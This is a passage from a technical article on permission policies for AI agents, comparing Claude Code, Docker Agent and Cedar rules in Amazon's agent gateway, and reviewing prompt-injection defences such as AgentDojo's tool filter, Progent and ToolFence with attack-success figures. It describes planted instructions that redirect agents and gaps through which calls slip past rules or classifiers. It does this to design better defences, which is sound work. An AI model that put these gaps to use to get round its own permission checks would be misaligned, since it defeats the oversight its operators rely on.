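Neither program considers which rule is more specific. Claude Code's order makes it easy to add a prompt to a broad permission, and Docker Agent's order makes it easy to exempt a harmless command from a broad prompt. If someone copies a policy from Claude Code to Docker Agent, the prompt before each push disappears and no error appears. Copying in the other direction only causes extra prompts, so Claude Code's order fails more safely. (Both programs match the text of a command, which an agent can often write in another way.)

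In Docker Agent, the more permissive session modes also override an ask rule in the agent's configuration. They don't override an ask rule that the user adds during the session, because Docker treats the configured rule as advice from the agent's author and the session rule as the user's decision.

### Settings that users cannot loosen

An organisation that uses Claude Code can deploy managed settings to its employees' machines. These settings override anything an employee sets in their own files or on the command line, except that for a few settings, a stricter value from the employee still applies. For example, an organisation can cap how much effort the model spends on a task, and an employee can lower that cap but not raise it.

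A deny rule in the managed settings works as a ceiling, but an allow list does not, because Claude Code combines lists from different files and an employee's allow rules add to the organisation's, according to Anthropic. Another managed setting closes this gap by making Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects, but it also discards any deny rules that employees had added for their own protection. Even then, calls outside the list produce a prompt, and the employee can approve them one at a time. For an unattended agent, a mode called dontAsk refuses calls that would need a prompt, which makes the list much closer to a ceiling.

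Organisations can deliver managed settings in several ways, and by default Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source that contains a policy. Suppose the security team keeps its refusals in a file on each machine, and another administrator later uses Anthropic's web console to set a default model. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code stops applying the refusals in the file without warning. A status command lists the skipped sources. Administrators can merge all the sources instead, but this also combines their allow rules, so Anthropic recommends it only if administrators control every source.

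A user-installed add-on that makes permission decisions can also approve a call that a rule refuses, if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a team or enterprise login. If either is in place, the refusal holds by default.

### Temporary elevation

An agent that is allowed to delete records rarely needs that permission all day. If the support company handles twelve privacy requests a month and opens access for fifteen minutes each time, the support agent can call delete_customer for three hours a month instead of about 720. A planted instruction can still redirect the agent during those fifteen minutes, so the exception also needs its limit on customer_id.

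Rules given to Claude Code at startup last for one session and leave the settings files unchanged. Claude Code also allows narrower approvals in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews calls in place of the user. If the classifier blocks an action, the user can approve it in the conversation, but Anthropic requires the message to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because a force-push overwrites a branch's history and the message doesn't identify the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones.

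Temporary access can also be too broad. When Docker Agent asks for confirmation, the user can put the session in autonomous mode with one key, and every call then runs unless a refusal or another mandatory check stops it. Sub-agents inherit the mode, and a resumed session keeps it. An employee who presses the key on Monday to finish one task will still have a nearly unrestricted agent if they resume the session on Friday. A time limit on the elevated access would prevent this.

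### How exceptions spread

The easiest exception to create is often a permanent one. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for every later session in the same repository. Claude Code keeps the rule in a personal file that it excludes from the shared code, so colleagues don't normally review it. The rule needs no stated reason or outside approver, and it has no expiry date. By contrast, an approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

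Users also write broad rules by hand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. An interpreter runs any program the agent gives it, including one that deletes files or starts other commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

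The wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a hand-written rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% had given the agent permission to run practically anything, including nearly everyone who had written a rule. Otherwise, the figure is about 24% of active users, which still means that roughly one in four had removed the limit on shell commands.

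Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. It published these numbers to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode. The users were programmers, who run shell commands all day, so exceptions would probably accumulate more slowly at a support desk.

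In auto mode, Claude Code applies allow rules before it consults the classifier. A broad rule, such as one that allows every Python command, would therefore keep the classifier from ever reviewing the commands that Anthropic considers most capable of causing damage. To prevent this, Claude Code sets broad rules aside when a session enters auto mode, including those that allow all shell commands, interpreters with any arguments, package managers' run commands or starting sub-agents. A narrow rule, such as one that allows only "npm test", stays in effect. Claude Code doesn't edit the settings files, and the broad rules return as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

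Anthropic acknowledges that any list of broad rules will be incomplete. Claude Code's Monitor tool also runs commands through the shell, and until version 2.1.236 a rule allowing the whole tool let those commands skip the classifier. An agent platform could avoid maintaining such a list by setting aside every exception that doesn't limit the values in the call, though this would mean reviewing some harmless calls.

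If the support company keeps making exceptions for delete_customer, it probably needs a different tool. It could add schedule_erasure, which accepts only the number of an approved privacy request and erases that customer's record after seven days unless an employee cancels. Because each call affects one record and an employee can cancel it, the company could put the tool in the write class. The support agent could then handle privacy requests within its ordinary ceiling.

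## What can rules on parameters do that classes cannot?

Like the exception for Maria Lopez's record, a parameter-level rule pairs a tool's name with a condition on the values in the call, but it can be permanent. Here are three for the support agent:

```
1. allow issue_refund      if amount <= 100
2. allow post_reply        if ticket_id = the ticket the employee opened
3. allow export_customers  if destination is on the approved list
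```

The table compares these rules with the agent's write ceiling, assuming that it has grants for all three tools.

| Proposed call | Write ceiling | Parameter-level rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | Runs | Runs |
| Refund $4,000 | Runs | Refused |
| Reply to the open ticket | Runs | Runs |
| Reply to another customer's ticket | Runs | Refused |
| Export to the company's auditor | Refused | Runs |
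| Export to an unknown address | Refused | Refused |

The class is too loose for refunds and replies, and too strict for exports. Changing the labels doesn't help. If the company labelled issue_refund dangerous, the $40 refund would fail too, and if it allowed export_customers by name, both exports would run.

A rule restricts only the parameters it mentions. Rule 1 doesn't check which order the agent refunds, and rule 3 lets the auditor receive any fields, including ones the audit doesn't need. Claude Code lets users refuse a call or require an approval prompt based on a single parameter's value. It doesn't let them allow a call that way because, Anthropic explains, one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe.

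### Cedar in Amazon's agent gateway

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, checks each call against Cedar rules. This feature left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a $450 refund through the gateway. The gateway receives the tool call and a token, which is a credential with claims about the user, such as a username and role. It uses these to build a request with four parts: the user, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments. The policy engine compares the request with every stored rule and returns "allow" or "deny". If no rule permits the call, it returns "deny".

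The support company's refund limit would look like this in Cedar, with a shortened name for the gateway:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The first half states who may call which tool through which gateway, and the "when" part sets the conditions. The role comes from the token, which the model can't alter. The model does supply the amount, so a planted instruction can influence it, but the rule still blocks any amount above 100.

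The export rule needs only a different condition, which checks whether the destination in the call is on an approved list. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses the same kind of condition to limit shipping quotes to three countries.

The reply rule is harder because it depends on which ticket the employee opened. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can check the tool's input parameters and the caller's identity, but neither includes that information.

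The company could put the ticket number in the token and issue a new token for each ticket. Alternatively, with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the program that runs the agent can add its own session values to each Cedar request, so a rule can compare the ticket_id in the call with the one in the session. The check works only if the program takes the session's ticket from the employee's click, not from the model's output.

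A third way is to check what the agent has already done. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the last hour. The support company could permit replies only to tickets the agent has already read. This rule is weaker than checking the employee's click, because a planted instruction could make the agent read another customer's ticket and then reply to it.

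Dogwood can also keep the running total that would stop a series of fifty $90 refunds. In AWS's example, a rule refuses transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000, so the third transfer of 1,000 fails. The total covers only one session, and whoever calls the gateway chooses the session's ID. If the support company starts a session for each ticket, a fraudster with fifty tickets can still collect fifty refunds. Keeping the total in the refund service would avoid this.

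The effect of a cap on a running total also depends on what the rule counts. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive at the same moment. A rule that counts completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero, while a rule that counts requests blocks the third.

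### Which values can a rule test?

Parameter-level rules work best on short values with a fixed type and a single meaning, such as an amount, a customer number or an entry from a list. The support company can therefore limit each search_customers call to 20 results. This makes copying the customer list slower, but the agent could still repeat the search.

Even simple values cause trouble when the model omits one. Suppose the destination in export_customers is optional, and the tool uses the last address if the call doesn't give one. The company could write its rule in two ways:

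```
A. allow export_customers
   refuse export_customers if destination is not on the approved list

B. allow export_customers if destination is on the approved list
```

If a call has no destination, the condition produces an error, and Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Under version A it skips the refusal, so the export runs, while under version B it skips the permission, so the export fails. The blog One Cloud Please demonstrates this problem with a rule meant to keep outsiders away from an administrator's connection. When the caller is an outsider, the program leaves out a value, so the refusal produces an error and Cedar lets the caller in.

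Cedar's designers considered refusing every request that triggers an error, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could stop a whole application. Cedar reports the errors, so an application can itself refuse the call, as Strands Agents does. Cedar's validator also warns about rules that read an optional value without first checking that it exists. Version B is still the better choice, because it stays safe if someone forgets the check.

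In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a model by its short name doesn't match a call that uses the full name. Claude Code rules also can't test a value nested inside a list or an object. Docker advises users to check a tool's exact parameter names, and whether each parameter takes a string or a list, before writing a pattern.

Shell commands are much harder to restrict. A shell command is a small program, and the same action can be written in many ways, so a pattern that matches the text will catch only some of them. Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". It also warns that a rule refusing a program covers the form the agent usually writes, but is not a security boundary around that program.

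Anthropic recommends restricting web access by blocking the shell's network programs and giving the agent a separate tool for fetching pages. Claude Code extracts the website's name from the address given to that tool and compares it with the approved names. Because the shell rules can miss some forms of a command, Anthropic also recommends a sandbox when the restriction must hold.

When an agent proposes a shell command, Docker Agent classifies it as safe, destructive or unknown. Its balanced mode runs safe commands and asks the user before running the rest, so a harmful command in an unfamiliar form still leads to a prompt.

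SQL has the same problem. The company could require every run_sql query to start with SELECT, the command for reading data, but the first word doesn't determine everything the query does. Cedar can't examine the query much further, because it supports only simple wildcards and not regular expressions (a standard notation for text patterns), according to AWS's *Limitations*. A program that parses the whole query would do better, and a database account with fewer rights would be more reliable still.

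Fixed rules are least suited to parameters that contain ordinary prose. A rule can limit the length of the body in post_reply, but it can't determine whether a street address in the body belongs to the customer receiving the reply. AWS lets a rule use the result of a separate detector for sensitive information, such as account numbers. This helps, but the detector can miss sensitive information, and an address it flags may be what the customer asked for.

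| Parameter | Possible condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| amount in issue_refund | At most 100 | Many small refunds |
| ticket_id in post_reply | Matches the open ticket | What the reply contains |
| destination in export_customers | Is on the approved list | Which fields the file includes |
| limit in search_customers | At most 20 | Repeated searches |
| body in post_reply | Passes a detector | Whatever the detector misses |
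| query in run_sql | Matches a text pattern | Most of what SQL can do |

### Bounded and open-ended tools

*Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) proposes distinguishing bounded tools from dynamic ones. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A bounded tool has a complete, versioned description of its inputs, outputs and errors, so software can decide whether a call or a result conforms to it. A dynamic tool has a deliberately open-ended interface, such as a question in plain English, which only a model or a person can interpret. A bounded tool's effects can still be unpredictable. For example, a refund tool can be bounded even if nobody knows whether the bank will accept the payment.

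Pelov argues that "a policy cannot be written over opaque strings". If a model has to interpret the call, two enforcement points may decide differently. An auditor who reads the log a year later also has to interpret the call again, whereas software could check a bounded call against the description in force when the call was made.

Under MCP, a tool that accepts any input and is described only in prose meets the standard as fully as one with strict types. Pelov identifies three other gaps: only the provider vouches that a tool behaves as described, calls aren't tied to the version that was reviewed, and error messages are free text. The draft proposes no solution, though Pelov reports building a working prototype.

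A company that writes rules should probably apply Pelov's distinction to each parameter rather than to the whole tool. In post_reply, ticket_id is an exact value and body is open-ended. The rule on ticket_id is worth having even though nobody can write a good one for body. The input to run_sql doesn't fit either kind well. It is formally just a string, so every command conforms to the description, including one that erases the database.

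Exact rules on inputs are possible even though MCP has no bounded label. Amazon's gateway generates the types for its Cedar rules from the tools' existing MCP descriptions. If a description is vague, the company can put a stricter tool in front of the original.

### Splitting a broad tool into narrow ones

If a parameter is hard to restrict, the company can sometimes remove it. The new schedule_erasure tool did this by accepting only the number of an approved request. The same approach works for other tools:

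| Broad tool | Narrow replacements | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| issue_refund | refund_up_to_100, refund_any_amount | write, dangerous |
| post_reply | reply_to_open_ticket | write |
| export_customers | save_list_internally, send_list_to_auditor | write, dangerous |
| run_sql | complaints_by_product, complaints_by_week, late_orders, refund_totals | read |

In reply_to_open_ticket, the agent supplies only the text, and the company's software supplies the ticket. The reporting agent gets four fixed queries instead of all of SQL. Function-level policy now meets most of the company's needs because the limits are built into the tools. A write ceiling permits small refunds and blocks large ones.

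These changes turn eight tools into thirteen. That is manageable in a small catalogue, but the number grows quickly when several conditions apply at once. If refund limits differ for three grades of staff and four currencies, the company needs twelve refund tools, whereas with rules on parameters it needs one tool and a few rules. The fixed queries are also less flexible. If a manager asks which complaints came from customers who had moved house, someone has to build another tool.

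Splitting tools into narrower ones gives the model more similar tools to choose from, and each tool's description takes up space in the model's context. AWS also limits the combined description of all tools under one policy engine to 400 KB. The size of that description depends on the number of tools and the complexity of their parameters. Narrow tools usually have simple parameters, so thirteen of them may not take much more space than the original eight.

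Hiding tools that an agent can't use reduces the problem. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Amazon's gateway hides any tool that the rules would always refuse. The support agent would therefore never see refund_any_amount. If it instead had a single issue_refund tool with a $100 limit, it would still see the tool and might waste time proposing larger refunds.

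AWS objects that checks inside tools become hard to audit when they are scattered across many services. That is a good reason not to split a tool over a number that changes often, such as a refund limit. Splitting suits limits that rarely change, such as allowing replies only to the open ticket, and tools like run_sql for which no good rule exists.

### Seventy entries or six hundred

Suppose the company grows to 10 agents and 60 tools. With classes, it needs one label per tool and one ceiling per agent, or 60 + 10 = 70 entries. A table that lists every agent's permission for every tool needs 10 × 60 = 600 entries.

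Parameter conditions add entries to either total. If 20 of the tools each need one condition that is the same for every agent, the company writes 20 more entries. If every agent has its own limits, the company writes 200 more.

| Policy | Entries | To add a tool | To add an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes and ceilings | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Classes, ceilings and 20 shared conditions | 90 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
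| Full table | 600 | 10 | 60 |
| Full table with separate conditions | 800 | 10 or 20 | 80 |

The figure of 70 assumes that each agent receives a grant for everything within its ceiling. If the company instead grants tools individually and each agent needs 12, classes require another 120 entries, for a total of 190. The figure of 600 overstates the entries a table needs if the policy refuses whatever it doesn't list. The company then has to write down only the 120 permissions, and the policy refuses the other 480 combinations automatically, though someone still has to consider all ten agents whenever the company adds a tool.

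Amazon's gateway could hold the larger policies, but with little room to spare. AWS allows 1,000 rules per engine and 200 KB of rules per gateway. The refund rule above takes up roughly 340 bytes with a real gateway's longer name, so 600 rules of that length would nearly fill the space. One Cedar rule can cover many tools, so a sensible author would write far fewer. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a much smaller quota, 25 per engine, for rules that use an agent's history.

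Each numeric limit needs at least four tests: a value below it, the exact value, a value above it, and a call that omits the value. The 20 shared conditions therefore need at least 80 tests, and the 200 separate ones need at least 800.

A reasonable policy for this company would use classes for most tools and shared conditions for the 20 tools whose parameter values matter. It would set a separate limit for an agent only if the agent's job requires one. This policy would take 90 entries, before individual grants and exceptions.

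### Who can write, test and audit the rules?

A manager who knows an agent's job can set its ceiling or fill in a row of the full table. A parameter-level rule also requires knowledge of the tool. The head of support knows that the limit should be $100 but needs a developer's help to write the rule.

AWS tries to close this gap by letting people describe rules in plain English. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and other software checks the result. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against vague conditions, such as a "reasonable" amount, and against combining "and" with "or" unclearly. If the head of support writes "allow refunds for damaged goods or late orders under $100", the limit might apply to both kinds of refund or only to late orders. The head of support has to read the Cedar version, or at least test it, to find out which refunds the limit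 covers.

Software can find many errors before a rule takes effect. Cedar's validator compares each rule with the tools' descriptions and reports misspelt names and mismatched types. A second program, Cedar Analysis, translates the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for any rule that always or never applies. In one of AWS's examples, someone wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule permits refunds only if a customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible.

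Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule gives bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders above 200 units. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and Cedar Analysis reports the new version as more permissive. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that support this kind of reasoning, so that people can see how a new rule changes an agent's overall privileges. Cedar Analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's history-based conditions, such as running totals, so a company can't use it to check any set of rules that contains one.

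These programs can't check whether a valid rule is the one the company wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule below it permits only amounts under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is denied. Both versions are valid Cedar, and only a test with that amount or a careful reader would catch the difference.

Changes to a tool can also break rules. If a developer renames "amount" to "total", the old condition produces an error, and Cedar skips the rule. Running the validator again would catch the new name. If the developer keeps the name but switches the unit from dollars to cents, the type is still a whole number, so the validator does not detect the change. The company should repeat its tests whenever a tool's description or version changes.

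Amazon's gateway can run new rules in a log-only mode, which records each decision without blocking anything. The support company could try its $100 limit this way for a few weeks and see how many ordinary refunds the limit would have blocked. The trial would show little about attacks unless some occurred during it.

AWS says that auditors without a technical background can read Cedar rules. That is plausible for the refund limit, which reads almost like English without the identifiers. It is less plausible for several hundred rules, because a refusal in one rule can cancel a permission in another. An auditor can read 70 labels and ceilings in an afternoon, but can't tell from them whether the support agent can refund $40 or $4,000.

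## How much security does each level of detail buy?

Rules on parameters take more work to write and test than labels and ceilings, so the support company needs to know how many more attacks they would stop. Researchers estimate this by running an agent in a simulated workplace and planting instructions in the data it reads. They measure how often the attacker succeeds (the attack success rate) and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes (its utility). A policy that refuses every tool call stops every attack, so a low attack success rate is only impressive if utility stays high.

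### AgentDojo and its tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment in which Shavit later measured how much is lost when a tool is mislabelled. Its four settings are an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. Users set 97 tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill. Attackers have 27 goals, such as sending as much money as possible to their own account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the mailboxes, accounts and bookings to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the attacker's planted text.

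One of AgentDojo's defences is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any data, a model uses the user's request to pick the tools the task needs from the catalogue, and the software removes the rest. For "summarize my emails", the agent might keep only the tool that reads email, so an instruction hidden in a message can't make it send email. The filter is a function-level policy that a model writes for each task.

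With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter lowered attack success to 7.5%. In a separate comparison of attack wordings, an attack that addressed the user and the model by name succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o agent 47.7% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the filter's success to the many test cases in which the user's task requires only reading data but the attacker's goal requires writing data.

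The filter can't stop an attack that needs only the task's own tools, as in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill must keep the payment tool. The filter also fails when nobody can list the necessary tools in advance, as with "sort out ticket 4812". If the model leaves out issue_refund, the agent can't refund the customer for the broken kettle, but including it lets an attacker misuse it through a planted instruction.

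Debenedetti and colleagues point out another weakness that their tests don't cover. If one conversation contains several tasks, an attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to wait until a later task makes the tool needed for the attack available again.

### Progent: rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write a policy for each task, but the policy's rules can test the values in a tool call. A rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, which can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. The policy's author can have the software respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent tries something else. Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls, and it refuses any call that no rule allows.

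The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool catalogue, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. For "sort out ticket 4812", the policy might develop like this:

```
Policy 1:  allow get_ticket    when ticket_id = 4812

Policy 2:  allow get_ticket    when ticket_id = 4812
           allow issue_refund  when order_id = 7731 and amount <= 100
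           allow post_reply    when ticket_id = 4812

Policy 3:  as policy 2, but issue_refund only when amount = 40
```

The model that proposed policy 2 had just read the customer's message, so the message could have influenced it. Progent therefore hands every proposed change to a solver, a program that can decide whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. For each tool, the solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing:

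```
calls allowed by new policy ⊆ calls allowed by old policy
```

Going from policy 2 to policy 3 is a narrowing, because policy 2's $100 limit already allowed a refund of exactly $40. Going from policy 1 to policy 2 is an expansion, because policy 1 didn't allow the $40 refund. A change that removes ten permissions and adds one is also an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval, so the set of permitted calls can't grow unless someone or something approves it. Cedar Analysis similarly compares two versions of a company's rules, but Progent makes the comparison during a task.

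Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. Utility stayed about the same in both. In AgentDojo, the tool filter did worse than Progent on both security and utility. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the filter having to either block or allow a tool completely.

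They also compared four ways of handling changes to the policy in AgentDojo:

| Setting | What happens to an expansion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Automatic refusal | Refused, while narrowings still apply | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Approved | 1.0% |
| Human review | A person decides, and also checks the first policy | 0% |

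The first policy, which the model wrote before seeing any untrusted data, accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points by which attack success fell.

The solver is easy to overrate because the headline figures come from the automatic approval setting, where its verdict blocks nothing. They show that GPT-4o rarely added a harmful permission, even after reading planted text. When Shi and colleagues also planted text aimed at the policy writer, including instructions to allow every tool, attack success rose only slightly. The solver matters when something refuses the expansions. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would see few of them, but in the human review setting that person would also have to check a new policy at the start of every task. The 0% in that setting depends on a careful reviewer who never allows payments to just anyone and who rejects the attacker's address.

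The AgentDojo figures also rely on something close to a capability class. Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, with any parameters, and used detailed rules only for the other tools. They also dropped two of the 27 attacker goals, both attempts to steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because no policy on tool calls can distinguish a fair recommendation from a planted one.

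Most of the remaining failures in ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate tool. Conditions on parameters don't help here, because the mistake is in the choice of tool. Handwritten rules by people who knew which tools to trust reduced attack success in ASB to 0%.

### ToolFence: where a value came from

Progent's conditions test what a value is, and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) adds a test of where it came from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and an attacker's message proposes paying $100 to another account. Both payments use the same tool and amount, and the attacker's account number looks as valid as the real one, but the user never named the attacker's message as a source.

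ToolFence turns the user's request into narrow grants. For each sensitive parameter, a grant requires either an exact value from the request or a trusted record, or a value that a named tool has returned in this session. Parameters that carry no risk are unrestricted. Each grant also specifies the stage of the task at which the agent may use it and how many times. A model writes the grants, and ordinary code checks each call against them.

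Suppose a support employee types "read ticket 4812 and refund $40 on order 7731". The grant for the refund would be:

```
issue_refund
  order_id:  7731, from the employee's request
  amount:    40, from the employee's request
  stage:     after get_ticket
  budget:    1 call
```

The table compares this grant with less detailed policies when the ticket contains planted instructions. We assume that the agent has ordinary grants for everything within its write ceiling and that the tool filter has kept get_ticket and issue_refund.

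| Planted call | Fixed write ceiling | Tool filter | ToolFence grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the attacker an administrator | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Reply to another customer's ticket | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Refund $40 on order 9002 | Runs | Runs | Refused, wrong order |
| Refund $40 on order 7731 again | Runs | Runs | Refused, budget spent |

The fixed rule "amount <= 100" would allow both of the extra refunds.

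The budget also handles dropped connections. ToolFence reserves one use before it sends the call, and returns that use only if it can verify that the call didn't take effect. If the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the use stays reserved, so the agent can't pay the same customer twice.

If the agent needs a tool that the first set of grants left out, ToolFence sends the request for a new grant to a separate model for review. That model receives the user's request, the tool, and where each value would have to come from, but not the values themselves. If it approves the grant, the agent proposes the call again and the code checks the values as usual. ToolFence stores the form of an approved grant, without its values, so a similar task later needs no new review.

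### How many attacks need another tool?

Li, Cao and Xiao went through all 629 AgentDojo cases and compared the tools that the user's task requires with the tools that the attack requires:

| Setting | Cases | Attack needs another tool | Attack uses only the task's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 240 | 222 | 18 (8%) |
| Slack | 105 | 86 | 19 (18%) |
| Travel | 140 | 114 | 6 (4%) |
| Bank | 144 | 102 | 42 (29%) |
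| Total | 629 | 524 | 85 (14%) |

The 20 missing cases are all in the travel setting and contain no malicious tool call to compare. Adding them to the 85 gives 105, or 16.7% of all cases, which probably explains the 17% in the original AgentDojo study.

A perfect tool filter would stop the 524 attacks that need another tool and none of the 85 that only change a parameter. This split depends on the tasks and the attackers' goals, so it will hold for newer models even though their attack success rates differ.

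The mix of tasks matters a great deal. In the office setting, many tasks only involve looking something up, whereas bank customers often want to make a payment, which requires the same kind of tool an attacker wants. The support agent routinely answers customers and pays refunds, so it is more like the bank. The reporting agent only reads, so any attack that changes something would need another tool.

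### What the extra detail added

Li, Cao and Xiao ran the tool filter and ToolFence on the same models. These are their AgentDojo results for Qwen3-max, averaged over six ways of wording the planted instruction:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
| Tool filter | 48.3% | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

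The tool filter achieved 93% of ToolFence's reduction in attack success, but it lowered utility by 18 points even when nobody was attacking. From this table alone, the support company might conclude that the main benefit of detailed rules is to let the agent finish its work.

The security gap is wider in the other three benchmarks. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many records in a long task, and MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions. The ASB tests combine planted text in tool results with false entries in the agent's memory.

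| Attack success on Qwen3-max | None | Tool filter | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 40.4% | 29.4% |

In these three, the tool filter achieved 69% to 88% of ToolFence's reduction. Across all four, the filter lowered utility on tasks without attacks by 17 to 21 points, compared with one to four points for ToolFence.

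Attacks in AgentLAB succeed against ToolFence more often than those in the other benchmarks. The attackers plant false records that make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes approves a grant that is too broad. A value from the authorised source can also be false.

ToolFence differs from the tool filter in two ways at once, because it checks values and can also add a missing tool halfway through a task. To see which feature did what, Li, Cao and Xiao removed them one at a time. They used a different model, Llama3.3-70B, and the mixed attacks from ASB:

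| Version | Utility under attack | Attack success | Model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Without checks on values | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| Without new grants during the task | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| Without automatic approval of reads | 43.8% | 5.1% | 1.6 | 2.2× |
| A model reviews every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |

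The version without checks on values is the fairest available stand-in for function-level control, since everything else stays the same. It cut attack success from 45.4% to 24.0%, and adding the checks cut it further to 5.1%. Each level of detail accounted for about half of the total reduction. The checks on values had almost no effect on utility.

ToolFence's high utility comes from the grants it can add during a task. Without them, utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than with no defence, and attack success hardly changed. This suggests that much of the tool filter's poor utility comes from having to choose every tool in advance. A function-level policy that allowed requests for missing tools during a task might be nearly as useful as ToolFence, though less secure.

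Approving some reads automatically reduced model reviews from 1.6 to 0.9 per task, with no measured loss of security. The exemption covers only local reads that a reviewer has seen before and whose parameters all come from the user. Reading a web address that the agent found in a page still requires review. Shavit exempted nearly the same local reads and also found no loss of security. Progent's AgentDojo run let non-sensitive reads through as well. Evidence from three systems therefore supports giving harmless local reads their own class and writing no rules for their parameters.

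### The 89% figure

Another result from Li, Cao and Xiao suggests that function-level control adds very little security. They collected calls proposed by a small model, Qwen3-8B, in AgentDojo's banking suite and in ASB, and checked them against increasingly detailed grants. Grants that named only the tool allowed 89% of the unauthorised calls, while grants with all four kinds of limit allowed under 2%. Every version allowed all 227 legitimate calls.

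The percentage depends heavily on which unauthorised calls went into the test. There were 285:

| Limit in the grant | Additional unauthorised calls it stopped |
|---|---|
| Tool | 31 |
| Source of each value | 23 |
| Stage of the task | 113 |
| Budget | 113 |
| None of these | 5 |

Li, Cao and Xiao added two kinds of violation to the calls they collected: using a grant at the wrong stage and using it again after the budget had run out. These account for 226 of the 285 calls. A grant that names only a tool specifies no stage or budget, so it was bound to accept all 226. It accepted 28 of the other 59, or 47%.

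Repeated calls are dangerous, as the fifty $90 refunds showed, but nobody knows what share of real attacks they make up. A test with twice as many of them would have produced a figure above 89%, so the counts of what each limit caught are more informative than the percentage.

All five calls that got past every limit came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Someone had presumably deceived the user before the agent was involved. Checking the source of a value doesn't help in this case, because the wrong account came from a trusted source.

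The support company has a milder form of this problem whenever the order number comes from the ticket, because the customer wrote the ticket. Checking the number's source therefore doesn't replace looking up who owns the order.

### Newer models and less predictable tasks

The ToolFence tests used only models from 2025 or earlier, and Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Some models from that period already resisted most attacks. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction in 6.8% of AgentDojo cases, and Shi and colleagues found that Progent lowered this to 0.5%. If later models resist attacks even better, detailed rules would prevent very few attacks, even if they stopped a large share of those that remained.

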